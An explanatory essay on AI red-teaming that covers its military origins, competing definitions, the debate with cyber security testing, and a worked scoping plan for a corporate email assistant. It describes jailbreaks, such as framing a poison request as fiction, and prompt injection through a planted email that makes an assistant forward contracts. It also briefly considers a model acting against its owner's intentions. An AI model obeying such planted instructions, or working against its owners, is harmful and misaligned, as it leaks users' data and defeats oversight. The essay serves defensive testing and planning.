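# Combining security engineering, adversarial machine learning and governance standards in red-teaming AI systems

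## What does red-teaming an AI system mean?

Red-teaming is testing in which a team acts as an adversary to find weaknesses in a system. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, this can mean persuading a chatbot to give advice that its developer trained it to withhold, or sending an AI office assistant an email containing malicious instructions to see whether it leaks the files it can access. The system's owner authorises the test beforehand and receives the results, so that engineers can fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

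Red-teaming an AI system draws on three fields. Security engineering, which builds and tests systems to withstand attack, contributes a process for imitating realistic attackers. Testers decide who the likely attacker is, agree limits with the system's owner, and write up what they find. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models (programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules) and of defences against those attacks. It contributes ways of making models fail, many of which have no counterpart in ordinary software, where a programmer can usually point to the faulty line. Governance, meaning the laws, standards and company policies around the technology, sets out who must test, at what stage, and what they must record so that someone else can check it.

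### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming goes back to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game created by a lieutenant named Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son. The Prussian army adopted it in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The RAND Corporation, a research institute that ran simulations for the US government during the Cold War, used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Security professionals still call the attacking side the red team and the defending side the blue team.

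The military later also began using the term more loosely. After the intelligence failures that preceded the September 11 attacks and the Iraq War, the US Army taught red-teaming at Fort Leavenworth as a method of criticism. Officers learned to challenge assumptions and argue the unpopular case before a plan was carried out, without having to simulate an attack. Both meanings are still in use, and some of the present confusion about AI red-teaming comes from the looser one.

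Computer security adopted the adversarial sense of red-teaming. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. By the 1990s, specialist groups called "tiger teams" did much the same work for hire. After 2001, the exercises expanded to include entering buildings and deceiving employees into giving access (social engineering).

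According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what they describe as the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Members of the public used laptops to try to get language models from several companies to produce false or harmful output. Unlike the NSA's evaluators, these participants attacked by typing sentences to a model and were not asked to break into anyone's network.

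### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

Security testers distinguish three kinds of work that outsiders tend to treat as one. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) arranges them by depth, from a broad, shallow search to a full imitation of an attacker. As an example, a company might give its staff an email assistant that summarises incoming mail, drafts replies and sends them on request.

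A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known weaknesses that does not exploit them. It is usually part of a wider assessment, which begins with an inventory of everything the system depends on, including data sources, model versions, software libraries and outside connections. The assessors compare that inventory with catalogues of known attacks, check the settings and access controls, and rate each problem by risk. A scan of the email assistant might find an outdated library or a debugging page left open by mistake. It would not show what an intruder could do with either, or whether two minor faults could combine into a serious one.

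A penetration test is a time-limited search for exploitable flaws within an agreed scope, in which testers actually attack the system. If the assessment found that the assistant accepts unlimited queries, a tester might automate thousands of them and examine the responses. Harguess and Ward note that testers usually work on a replica or in a staging environment, because an attack on the live service could corrupt the model or expose users' data. They also note that the scope often covers only a single interface and excludes deception of staff and physical entry.

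A red team starts from a particular adversary and a goal. For example, it could act as a commercial rival trying to obtain the finance director's contracts. It could combine a deceptive phone call, a stolen password and a malicious message to the assistant, dropping any route that proved slow. The blue team often gets no warning, so the exercise also tests whether anybody notices the attack. This realism limits coverage. A team that reaches the contracts on its second attempt has shown that one path exists but has learned little about the others, so an organisation that runs red-team exercises still needs scans.

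These distinctions are clearer in conventional security than in AI, where Harguess and Ward find few standardised methods and few experienced practitioners. A client commissioning such work will learn more about it from its written scope than from its name in the contract.

### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained component of an AI system. In the email assistant, it is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text that produces text in response to text input. On its own, it cannot read or send email. The AI system is the model together with the software, data, tools and people around it. In the email assistant, these include the code that fetches messages and places them in the model's input, the developer's standing instructions, the permission to send email, the activity logs and the employee who approves a draft.

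Official documents use the term "AI system" inconsistently. President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) distinguished an AI model, "a component of an information system", from an AI system, which it defined as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "AI system" and "AI application" interchangeably, and sometimes extends "system" to include the organisation or society in which people use the technology.

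The difference between a model and the system around it matters in practice to testers. A model that follows instructions in a malicious email only produces odd text in a laboratory with no tools attached, but it can leak a contract if it has permission to send mail. A system can also be insecure even when malicious emails don't affect its model, for example if any employee can open its logs. Majumdar and colleagues criticize most AI red-teaming so far for examining the model and neglecting the rest of the system.

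An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. The email assistant becomes an agent once it can send a message or file a document itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, describes an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model, which produces text or other content, plus "scaffolding software that equips it with tools". NIST now writes "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI" because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to swap the terms. Existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. Agents have also become central to NIST's work on attacks, and the draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released in November concentrates on them and gives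 them their own index.

### Attackers and their methods

Before choosing a method, testers need a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. For the email assistant, one threat model is a stranger who wants the company's contracts, knows which product it uses, and can send mail to its staff but cannot log in. Another is a disgruntled employee who can log in. A defence that stops the stranger may not stop the employee. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and they add the stage at which the attack takes place. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker slips false records into the training data before the product exists.

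Tests are described by how much the attacker knows about the model. In white-box testing, the tester has full knowledge of the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that determine its output. A developer's own team, for instance, can use the weights to calculate which small change to an input will shift the output most. In black-box testing, the tester has access only to inputs and outputs, like a customer who can only type messages to a chatbot and read its answers.

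An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that led a vision model to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Such an example is interesting only if a person would still see a stop sign. Research on adversarial machine learning leaves out accidental failures, such as a model misreading a sign covered in snow.

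Language models brought two further attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for making a poison might obtain them by presenting the request as dialogue for a novel. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. An outsider plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them against the user's interest. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and the assistant forwards them. The terms are not quite settled. Vassilev and colleagues list "indirect prompt injection" separately from "prompt injection" in their index of attacks, and the planted email is the indirect kind.

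### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long classified the harm an attacker can do by which of three security goals it violates. Confidentiality means information reaches only the people entitled to it, and the assistant violates it by mailing a contract to a stranger. Integrity means nobody can alter data or behaviour without authority. It fails if planted text makes the assistant report the wrong account number when summarising an invoice. Availability means the service works when people need it. An attacker harms only availability by sending messages that take so much processing that the assistant stalls.

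Vassilev and colleagues use nearly the same scheme for machine learning, but replace confidentiality with "privacy compromises". This category includes attacks specific to models, such as membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data, and model extraction, in which the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct information about the model. Some techniques can serve more than one goal, and their index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. A tester who finds that the email assistant obeys a planted instruction therefore still has to establish what an attacker could achieve by planting one.

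Their list for generative AI also includes misuse, a category missing from their list for predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). The poison instructions show why they needed it. No private record leaked and the service ran normally. One could call the episode a failure of integrity, since the model departed from its developer's intention, but the person at risk may never have used the system. The classic goals protect a system and its owner, and are poorly suited to dangers to third parties.

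### Competing definitions of AI red-teaming

"Red-teaming" does not always mean the same activity. NIST's glossary entry for *red team* gives the definition used for US national security systems: a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. Its entry for *red team exercise* similarly describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The 2023 executive order instead defined "AI red-teaming" as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

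| | Computer security | 2023 executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An organisation's security | An AI system |
| Adversary | The team emulates one | Teams "most often" adopt adversarial methods |
| Setting | The operational environment | Often a controlled environment, in collaboration with developers |
| Findings | The impact of successful attacks, and what works for the defenders | Flaws generally, including discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour |

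If testers put several hundred ordinary questions to a recruitment chatbot and discover that it rates women's applications lower than men's, they have done AI red-teaming under the order, but not by the computer-security definition, because they imitated no adversary. If a team persuades a help-desk employee to reveal a password and then copies a company's model from its server, any security professional would recognise that as red-teaming. However, it fits the order's wording poorly because the flaw lay in the help desk and not in an AI system.

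The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, pointed out that the order's definition was not limited to security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. The group added that definitions and legal protections for testers might both have to change as a result. The wording mattered because the order also directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to establish guidelines within 270 days for developers' red-teaming tests.

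President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the working definition of AI red-teaming that Majumdar and colleagues gave later that year follows the order's definition almost phrase for phrase. They want a broader meaning, closer to the Fort Leavenworth sense, in which a red team would start work before a model exists and ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might suffer if the product succeeds. These are good questions for a company to face. But if asking them counts as red-teaming, a firm could hold a searching meeting and truthfully announce that it had red-teamed its product, even though no one had attacked anything.

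It seems more useful to require an adversary, as computer security does, and to count harmful output as a finding, as the order does, whether or not one considers such testing part of security. Under this definition, the DEF CON exercise and the theft of the model through the help desk are both red-teaming. The questions to the recruitment chatbot are a valuable evaluation but not red-teaming, because they do not show how the chatbot would behave if someone were trying to make it fail.

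## Is testing AI a branch of security testing?

If a red team has to imitate an adversary, AI red-teaming seems to belong in computer security, where testers have done this for decades. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that it does. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre with US government funding. They call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, meaning security testing adapted to a new technology, as testers earlier adapted it to the internet and then to cloud services.

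Whether AI testing is a branch of security testing affects who does the work. A company that thinks it is would have its existing security team test its email assistant, and would add people who understand models. Otherwise, the company would set up a separate team with its own methods and rules for reporting findings.

### The argument for one discipline

Sinha and colleagues point out that someone who wants to steal a company's contracts will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it is in a model or a badly configured server. Neither a team that attacks only the model nor a conventional security team imitates this attacker. The first will miss the server, and the second may find the server but never think of emailing instructions to the AI assistant.

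They then point out that an AI system is mostly ordinary software, and that serious weaknesses tend to come from how its parts depend on one another. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and engineers can build a secure system out of insecure components if they put the right controls around them. Suppose the model in the email assistant sometimes obeys planted instructions. If the surrounding software blocks all mail to unknown addresses, a stranger cannot use the assistant to send himself the contracts. A test of the model alone would give the same result with or without that block.

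Finally, Sinha and colleagues think it would be easier, faster and cheaper to extend the arrangements security testers already have than to build a second set for AI. Security testers have written agreements on what they may do, established routes for reporting flaws privately, and shared tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, each of which gathers a large number of attack tools that testers can use together. Most open-source tools for AI red-teaming are research code, often without regular maintenance, and they largely do not cover the software around the model.

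The points about attackers and software are convincing, but they show only that someone should test the model and the surrounding software together, which two separate professions could do by cooperating. Whether AI red-teaming should become part of security testing depends on the point about experience, and so on whether procedures written for ordinary software suit models. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises people who evaluate AI to "avoid reinventing the wheel", but it doesn't settle that question. It places AI red-teaming under software testing and evaluation in general, which includes many tests that involve no attacker.

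### Two separate literatures

Sinha and colleagues support their case with a literature comparison from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, an SEI technical report of the same year that six of the seven researchers also helped to write. The comparison covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming, and recorded which stages of an exercise each paper described.

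All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the system's owner agree on goals and limits. They also did not report scanning, vulnerability analysis (working out which weaknesses are worth attacking) or exploitation of conventional software.

The security company Adversa AI summarizes the review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. According to the summary, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks and 8 reported responsible disclosure. These figures need some caution because the summary also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85%, without explaining how that fits with 93 out of 99.

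The comparison is good evidence that two research communities publish with little contact. Those 99 papers cover prompts in detail but not how to agree a scope with a client. The comparison is much weaker evidence about what working red teams do. A researcher who attacks a public chatbot through her own account has no client, so she has no pre-engagement stage to report. Commercial testers do have clients, who usually keep the reports private. Some of the zeros may also come from how reviewers sort papers, since they might well classify a security team's account of breaking into a bank through its chatbot as an AI paper.

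A count also gives every paper the same weight. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) would count as much as a study of a single jailbreak, although it draws on the work of Microsoft's red team, which aims to imitate real attacks on complete systems and not only on models. Some of what determines whether an exercise works would not appear under any stage. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 red-teamers and found obstacles inside their organisations, including the marginalisation of vulnerable team members.

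A small exercise gives more direct support to the claim about the weakest link. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham of the SEI describe a wargame they staged about drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. In the scenario, an AI agent lets one person supervise the whole swarm, and a vision model looks for intruders. The red team, which did not know how the system worked inside, proposed 21 attacks. The defenders had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and Walsh and colleagues judged 10 of the 21 at least partly successful.

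One successful attack used decoys. The drones automatically left their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers created something ambiguous well away from where they meant to enter. This did not require the vision model to make a mistake, and the defenders had no plan for it. Another proposal was to dress intruders in patterns designed to hide them from the vision model, a standard idea in adversarial machine learning. The players could not settle on paper whether this would work and concluded that someone would have to try it. This was one scenario, worked out largely by discussion, but it illustrates that a team pursuing a goal may not need to fool the model.

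### The argument for a separate discipline

The opposing view starts from what counts as a flaw. In ordinary software, one demonstration of a bug usually settles the matter, but AI systems are expected to make some errors, and deciding when those errors amount to a flaw takes statistics and judgement. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) uses the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, and even a report of thousands of missed emails may only lead to an addition to the training data. But a simple way to get any message past the filter is a serious problem.

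*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) similarly argues that the risks in the several layers of an AI product differ in "what it means to establish that the vulnerability exists". If a server accepts requests without a password, a tester can prove it by connecting once. To show that jailbreaks consistently work on a model, the tester has to make many attempts, and somebody has to decide which answers were harmful.

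Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair. Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. Many companies offer their models only as an online service and change them without a visible version number, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a problem after the repair. Some weaknesses have no known repair. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that by 2025 researchers had studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade, with little progress in making the classifiers robust. They also concede that models fail in ways nobody predicted, and that it is often difficult to find out why.

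Together these points make a serious case against importing security procedures, which mostly assume that a tester can demonstrate a flaw, an engineer can locate its cause, and a fix will follow. If all three assumptions are doubtful for models, the procedures could produce a lot of paperwork about problems that nobody can resolve.

Cattell and colleagues want separate rules for AI. The main public register of software vulnerabilities requires a harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, which leaves out a model that treats one group worse than another. They propose the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Developers would have to document that intent and scope in more detail, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether a behaviour falls outside them.

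Others argue that testing AI takes different skills. In *AI Red Teaming*, Peterson (2025) calls retrofitting existing security teams for AI "inadequate and potentially dangerous". She writes that the job requires some linguistics and psychology, and that many successful AI red-teamers come from unusual backgrounds, including art and writing. Peterson is a marketing manager at TrojAI, which sells security for AI models and would gain if customers decided that their present teams were not enough.

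The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has also argued for keeping the two kinds of testing apart. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes prompt-based testing and cyber red-teaming as distinct activities that need different expertise and "can't be substituted for each other". *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, also from CSET, compares AI red-teaming to stress-testing software, which aims to find what breaks a program, not to imitate anyone in particular.

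### How good is the reply?

Sinha and colleagues answer the point about repair with two examples from their own field. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Security engineers cope with both by patching known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. So AI isn't unique in having flaws with no general fix, although such flaws may be more common there.

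They are less convincing on the nature of the flaws. They write that even if AI systems and software are different in kind, "the vulnerabilities to each are not". Yet in the same paper they list failure modes specific to AI and ask security teams to learn new techniques for them, such as randomised testing to capture behaviour that varies between runs.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a version of the claim that is easier to defend, in which only the outcome matters. An attacker might steal customer records by typing database commands into a web form, an old technique called SQL injection, or by giving instructions to a language model. The methods have little in common, but the company has suffered a security breach either way.

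AI companies already seem to divide flaws roughly along this line. Piao and colleagues examined the vulnerability policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks. When policies did address AI, they accepted reports of violations of the classic security goals 91% of the time. The figure was 71% for prompt injection, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucination, where a model presents invented information as fact. These figures show what vendors are willing to treat as security problems, and a vendor may have its own reasons for not accepting reports of jailbreaks.

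Judging an attack by its outcome works well for the email that makes an assistant leak contracts, but not for a chatbot's poison instructions, which endanger third parties. Sinha and colleagues accept that cyber red-teaming is mainly concerned with harm to organisations, and they advise security teams to consult psychologists, chemists or virologists when an exercise covers wider dangers. They also raise a useful security question about jailbreaks, which is whether the attacker could have found the same content with a web search. If so, the jailbreak adds little danger. But security testers have no special expertise in judging how dangerous the instructions are.

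A model that acts against its owner's intentions is another awkward case for security testing, because the software itself becomes the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compare this to how security teams plan for a disloyal employee. The comparison is a reasonable starting point, though an employer knows much more about what employees might want than a model's owner knows about the model's goals.

The case for treating AI red-teaming as security testing is strong when an attack leads to theft, tampering or an outage. For harmful content, security testing offers useful habits, such as naming a likely attacker, but not the knowledge needed to judge whether a result matters.

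### Looking beyond the finished product

Both sides in this dispute are mostly thinking of a team that tests something already built. Majumdar and colleagues think that is too late for many failures, and want red teams to question a project before it starts. They propose red-teaming at two levels. Model-level work uses practitioners' techniques for manipulating language models to look for the model's limits and unexpected behaviour. System-level work follows the whole project through seven stages.

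| Stage | Examples of what the red team examines |
|---|---|
| Inception | What the system must never be allowed to do |
| Design | How components might interact badly, and how users might come to over-rely on the system |
| Data | Which groups the training data underrepresents, and who could tamper with it |
| Development | Third-party code and tools that an attacker may have compromised |
| Deployment | Whether a failed update reduces the service or stops it altogether |
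| Maintenance | Whether monitoring would catch a slow decline in performance |
| Retirement | What data remains in backups, and which other systems still depend on this one |

Test results at each level guide testing at the other. For example, a model-level test of the email assistant might show that the model follows instructions hidden in a long email signature. The system-level team would then ask which departments receive mail from strangers, and might ask the model testers to try the kind of message those departments usually get.

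Majumdar and colleagues propose this framework but report no trial of it. They also admit that taking practices from cybersecurity "assumes transferability that may not hold", because AI systems behave probabilistically and are entangled with the people who use them. Few companies could afford adversarial scrutiny at all seven stages, and the framework gives little guidance on which to drop.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask whether red-teaming gives grounds for confidence. They examined public reports of six exercises. Five were companies' tests of their own products, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and the sixth was the public event at DEF CON. They also surveyed the research literature and the comments NIST received when it asked for views on red-teaming.

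They found little agreement on what a red team should test, who should be on it or what should happen afterwards. Some companies ran a single round, while others used early results to choose what to examine next. Most exercises had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, but these did not reliably lead to testing for a wide range of harms. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder kinds could go untested. Companies published specific examples of harmful output in only half the cases, though one released a full set of 38,961 attacks.

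Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited to what companies chose to disclose, and a company may do careful work in private. But outsiders can judge only from those disclosures, so the criticism holds for red-teaming as public assurance even where it is unfair to the testers.

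They respond with a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise. The questions include which version of the model the team tested, whether the team's resources resembled a real attacker's, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. A security tester would recognise most of them. Three of the five authors, Feffer, Sinha and Heidari, later joined in arguing that AI red-teaming belongs with cyber red-teaming, which can be read as their proposed solution to the vagueness they had found.

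### Letting the public attack

Another criticism of company red teams is that they look only for the harms their employer has thought of. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024 that recruited outsiders. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit to which several of the paper's writers belong, helped run all three.

The largest was a pilot with NIST, held online in September and October. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked three language models in three invented settings. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and TV guide. A film service could reasonably want to prevent spoilers, even though a security team would hardly count them as breaches.

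The organisers then chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers for a three-day exercise at a security conference. They worked in two teams and attacked office software from four companies that had applied to take part. They looked for six categories of risk and judged how useful NIST's list of generative-AI risks was as a guide to testing. The remaining exercise, with a Singapore government agency, examined cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

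Kennedy and colleagues report the results only in general terms. They think the approach can produce meaningful findings and is suitable for use elsewhere, and say that the Singapore exercise yielded data for building new tests. They don't report how many flaws participants found or compare the results with what a professional team would have found in the same models. The exercises therefore show that several hundred members of the public will volunteer for this work and that companies will submit products to it, but it is still unclear whether the public notices harms that professionals miss. The NIST pilot also asked participants to produce as many violations as they could, which may have encouraged the same preference for easy targets that Feffer and colleagues saw among crowdworkers.

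### Mixed teams

The two sides would hire similar teams. Sinha and colleagues would accept either a security team with added AI expertise or an AI team with added security expertise. Peterson, who warns against retrofitting, recommends a dedicated team of security professionals who know AI, data scientists trained in secure development, and people skilled at manipulating prompts. Majumdar and colleagues would add policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the field where the product will be used.

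AI testing also borrows more from security than talk of a separate discipline suggests. Cattell and colleagues modelled their proposal on how software companies handle vulnerability reports, and *FLARE-AI* (2026), a reporting system for AI flaws, draws on the same tradition. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that AI security is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity", but they want to reuse established methods wherever these work and develop new ones only where AI requires it.

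The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a specification for top-level AI red-teaming as the second most cost-effective measure. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such red-teaming. In discussing audits, Gekker and colleagues also note that few people understand AI systems, adversarial machine learning and the relevant attackers well enough to do the work. A company that wants a mixed team may therefore have trouble finding people for it.

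## How do teams decide what to test?

A mixed team is expensive and will find more to attack than it has time for. Suppose the company with the email assistant pays for 22 tester-days of attacks, or two people for eleven working days. Anyone can email its staff, so the testers can't try every message the assistant might read. Teams usually handle this with risk-based scoping, spending most of their time on attacks that seem both likely and damaging. Vassilev and colleagues divide risk into the same two parts, how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be.

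Much of the public guidance comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security non-profit. In OWASP's *AI security testing*, the team agrees on objectives, learns how the system works, identifies threats and writes attack scenarios before attacking the system.

### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

Scoping starts with assets, the things worth protecting. Before that step, OWASP's web page *AI Red Teaming* advises companies to list every AI system they run, give each an owner, and rate it by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and the harm it could do. An assistant that reads contracts and sends mail would rate high on all three, while a chatbot that answers questions about the canteen menu would not, and may not need a red team.

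The most obvious assets to protect are the contracts and other mail in the staff's mailboxes. Another is the service key, a secret string that the assistant's software uses instead of a password to access every mailbox in the company. The logs are also assets because they hold copies of the mail. If the vendor adapted the model to the company by training it on several years of customer correspondence, the model may retain traces of those letters, which also need protection.

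Next, the team diagrams how data moves. A stranger's email reaches the mail server. The assistant's code fetches it with the service key and places it in the model's input, below the developer's standing instructions and the employee's request. Other code reads the model's output and either displays a summary or carries out a command, such as sending a message.

The team marks the trust boundaries on this drawing, which are the points where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. One lies between the internet and the mail server, where the company probably already has a spam filter. A less obvious one lies inside the model's input, where the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's email become a single run of text. Programmers can usually keep commands and data apart in ordinary software, but a model has no equally reliable way to separate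 them. Another boundary lies just after the model. If the code carries out every send command the model outputs, a stranger's email can trigger messages sent with the employee's authority.

The drawing sometimes exposes a problem before anyone attacks the system. Here it shows that the service key opens every mailbox, although the assistant serves one employee at a time. The owner could restrict the key straight away, so the testers wouldn't need to demonstrate the problem.

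### From attackers to scenarios

The team then names the likely attackers and writes down what each can do. A stranger can send mail but cannot log in, and sees only what the assistant sends him. Someone who steals a contractor's laptop may find the service key on it. A bored or annoyed employee can type anything into the assistant.

A scenario joins an attacker, a route and an asset, in enough detail that one person could carry it out and another could judge whether it worked. "Prompt injection" is too vague. A usable version would be that a stranger emails the finance director, she asks for a summary, and the assistant follows an instruction in the email and forwards a contract to an outside address. The company's team settles on that scenario and three others:

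- A thief finds the service key and uses it to read mailboxes directly, without going through the model.
- An employee provokes the assistant into writing something rude.
- An outsider gets the model to reproduce customer letters from its training data.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) also has teams develop scenarios before running them, then try single prompts before attacking the whole system. This order saves time because testers can try hundreds of instructions on the model alone in an afternoon, then put the few that worked into real emails to see whether a contract leaves the company.

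### Public catalogues of attacks

A team that relies only on its own ideas will miss attacks that others have already documented. Several public catalogues help teams avoid this, and using them is voluntary.

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 is the most systematic. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and each of these headings can shorten a team's list. The stranger appears only after the assistant is in use, so the team can leave out attacks on its training. Those attacks belong on the list again if the vendor regularly retrains the model on incoming mail, because the stranger can then write some of the training data.

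An attacker's capabilities narrow the list of tests the most. For predictive AI, the taxonomy names six capabilities, including control of the training data, control of the source code and the ability to send queries, and it lists which ones each attack requires. A backdoor attack, which plants a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, typically requires control of some of the training data and of the later input that contains the trigger. If no plausible attacker has both, the team can test for other attacks instead.

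Teams can partly choose how much their testers know about the system. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box attacks between white-box and black-box ones. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which model a product uses but not how its vendor adapted it. A company with only 22 days might give its testers the assistant's standing instructions at the start. This makes the test less realistic, but the testers don't spend a week discovering what a patient attacker would eventually find out.

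The index gives each type of attack a number, and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the index lets people refer precisely to attacks and defences and helps companies that build compliance-checking products. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor on 9 November 2026. It keeps the same arrangement, and its separate index of attacks on agents is the natural place to look for threats to an email assistant that sends messages by itself. NIST is taking comments until 18 December, so the entries may still change.

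The 2025 taxonomy has two gaps that matter for scoping. It leaves attacks on the surrounding software to conventional security catalogues, so it does not include the stolen service key. It also does not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends heavily on the application.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the stages of an attack on an AI system. The community-written *AI Red Teaming Guide* calls it a knowledge base of tactics and techniques used against AI, similar to MITRE's ATT&CK, which security teams use for ordinary networks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given point, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The tactics begin well before any contact with the model. During reconnaissance, the stranger might learn from a job advertisement which assistant the company uses, and during resource development he might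 register a web address that resembles a supplier's. These stages help teams turn a type of attack into a scenario. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) directs threat modellers to ATLAS.

The best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August. The ranking below comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and the right-hand column applies each entry to the email assistant.

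| Rank | Risk | What it could mean for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | A planted email makes it forward a contract |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | It quotes one employee's salary letter to another |
| 3 | Excessive agency | It can delete mail, although nobody needs it to |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | An update brings in a compromised software library |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | False training records teach it to trust a fraudster's address |
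| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Someone floods it with long messages and runs up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | It confidently gives the wrong date for a payment |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | It reveals the developer's standing instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Its search index of old mail returns letters the user may not see |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software runs the model's text as a command without checking it |

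Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) attributes it mainly to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. All three determine how much an attacker can do with a successful planted email, so a team that finds unnecessary permissions should raise the impact rating of every scenario that could use them.

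The entries are broad and overlap, and the contract leak, for example, involves the top three. The list works best as a check on scenarios the team has already written. If no scenario matches an entry, the team needs a reason for leaving it out. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to the controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS. A tester can then report a finding once, and an auditor can look it up under whichever framework the company follows.

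### Dividing up 22 days

The team gives each scenario a likelihood and an impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Anyone can send the planted email, and contracts are valuable, so that scenario gets a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact. The thief must first find the key, but would then have access to every mailbox. Somebody will almost certainly get a rude reply out of the assistant, but this would only cause some embarrassment. A leak of old customer letters would be serious, but the team thinks an outsider is unlikely to recover any.

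| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak through a planted instruction | 4 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Stolen service key | 3 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Rude text | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Recovered training data | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores add up to 44, so each point buys half a day.

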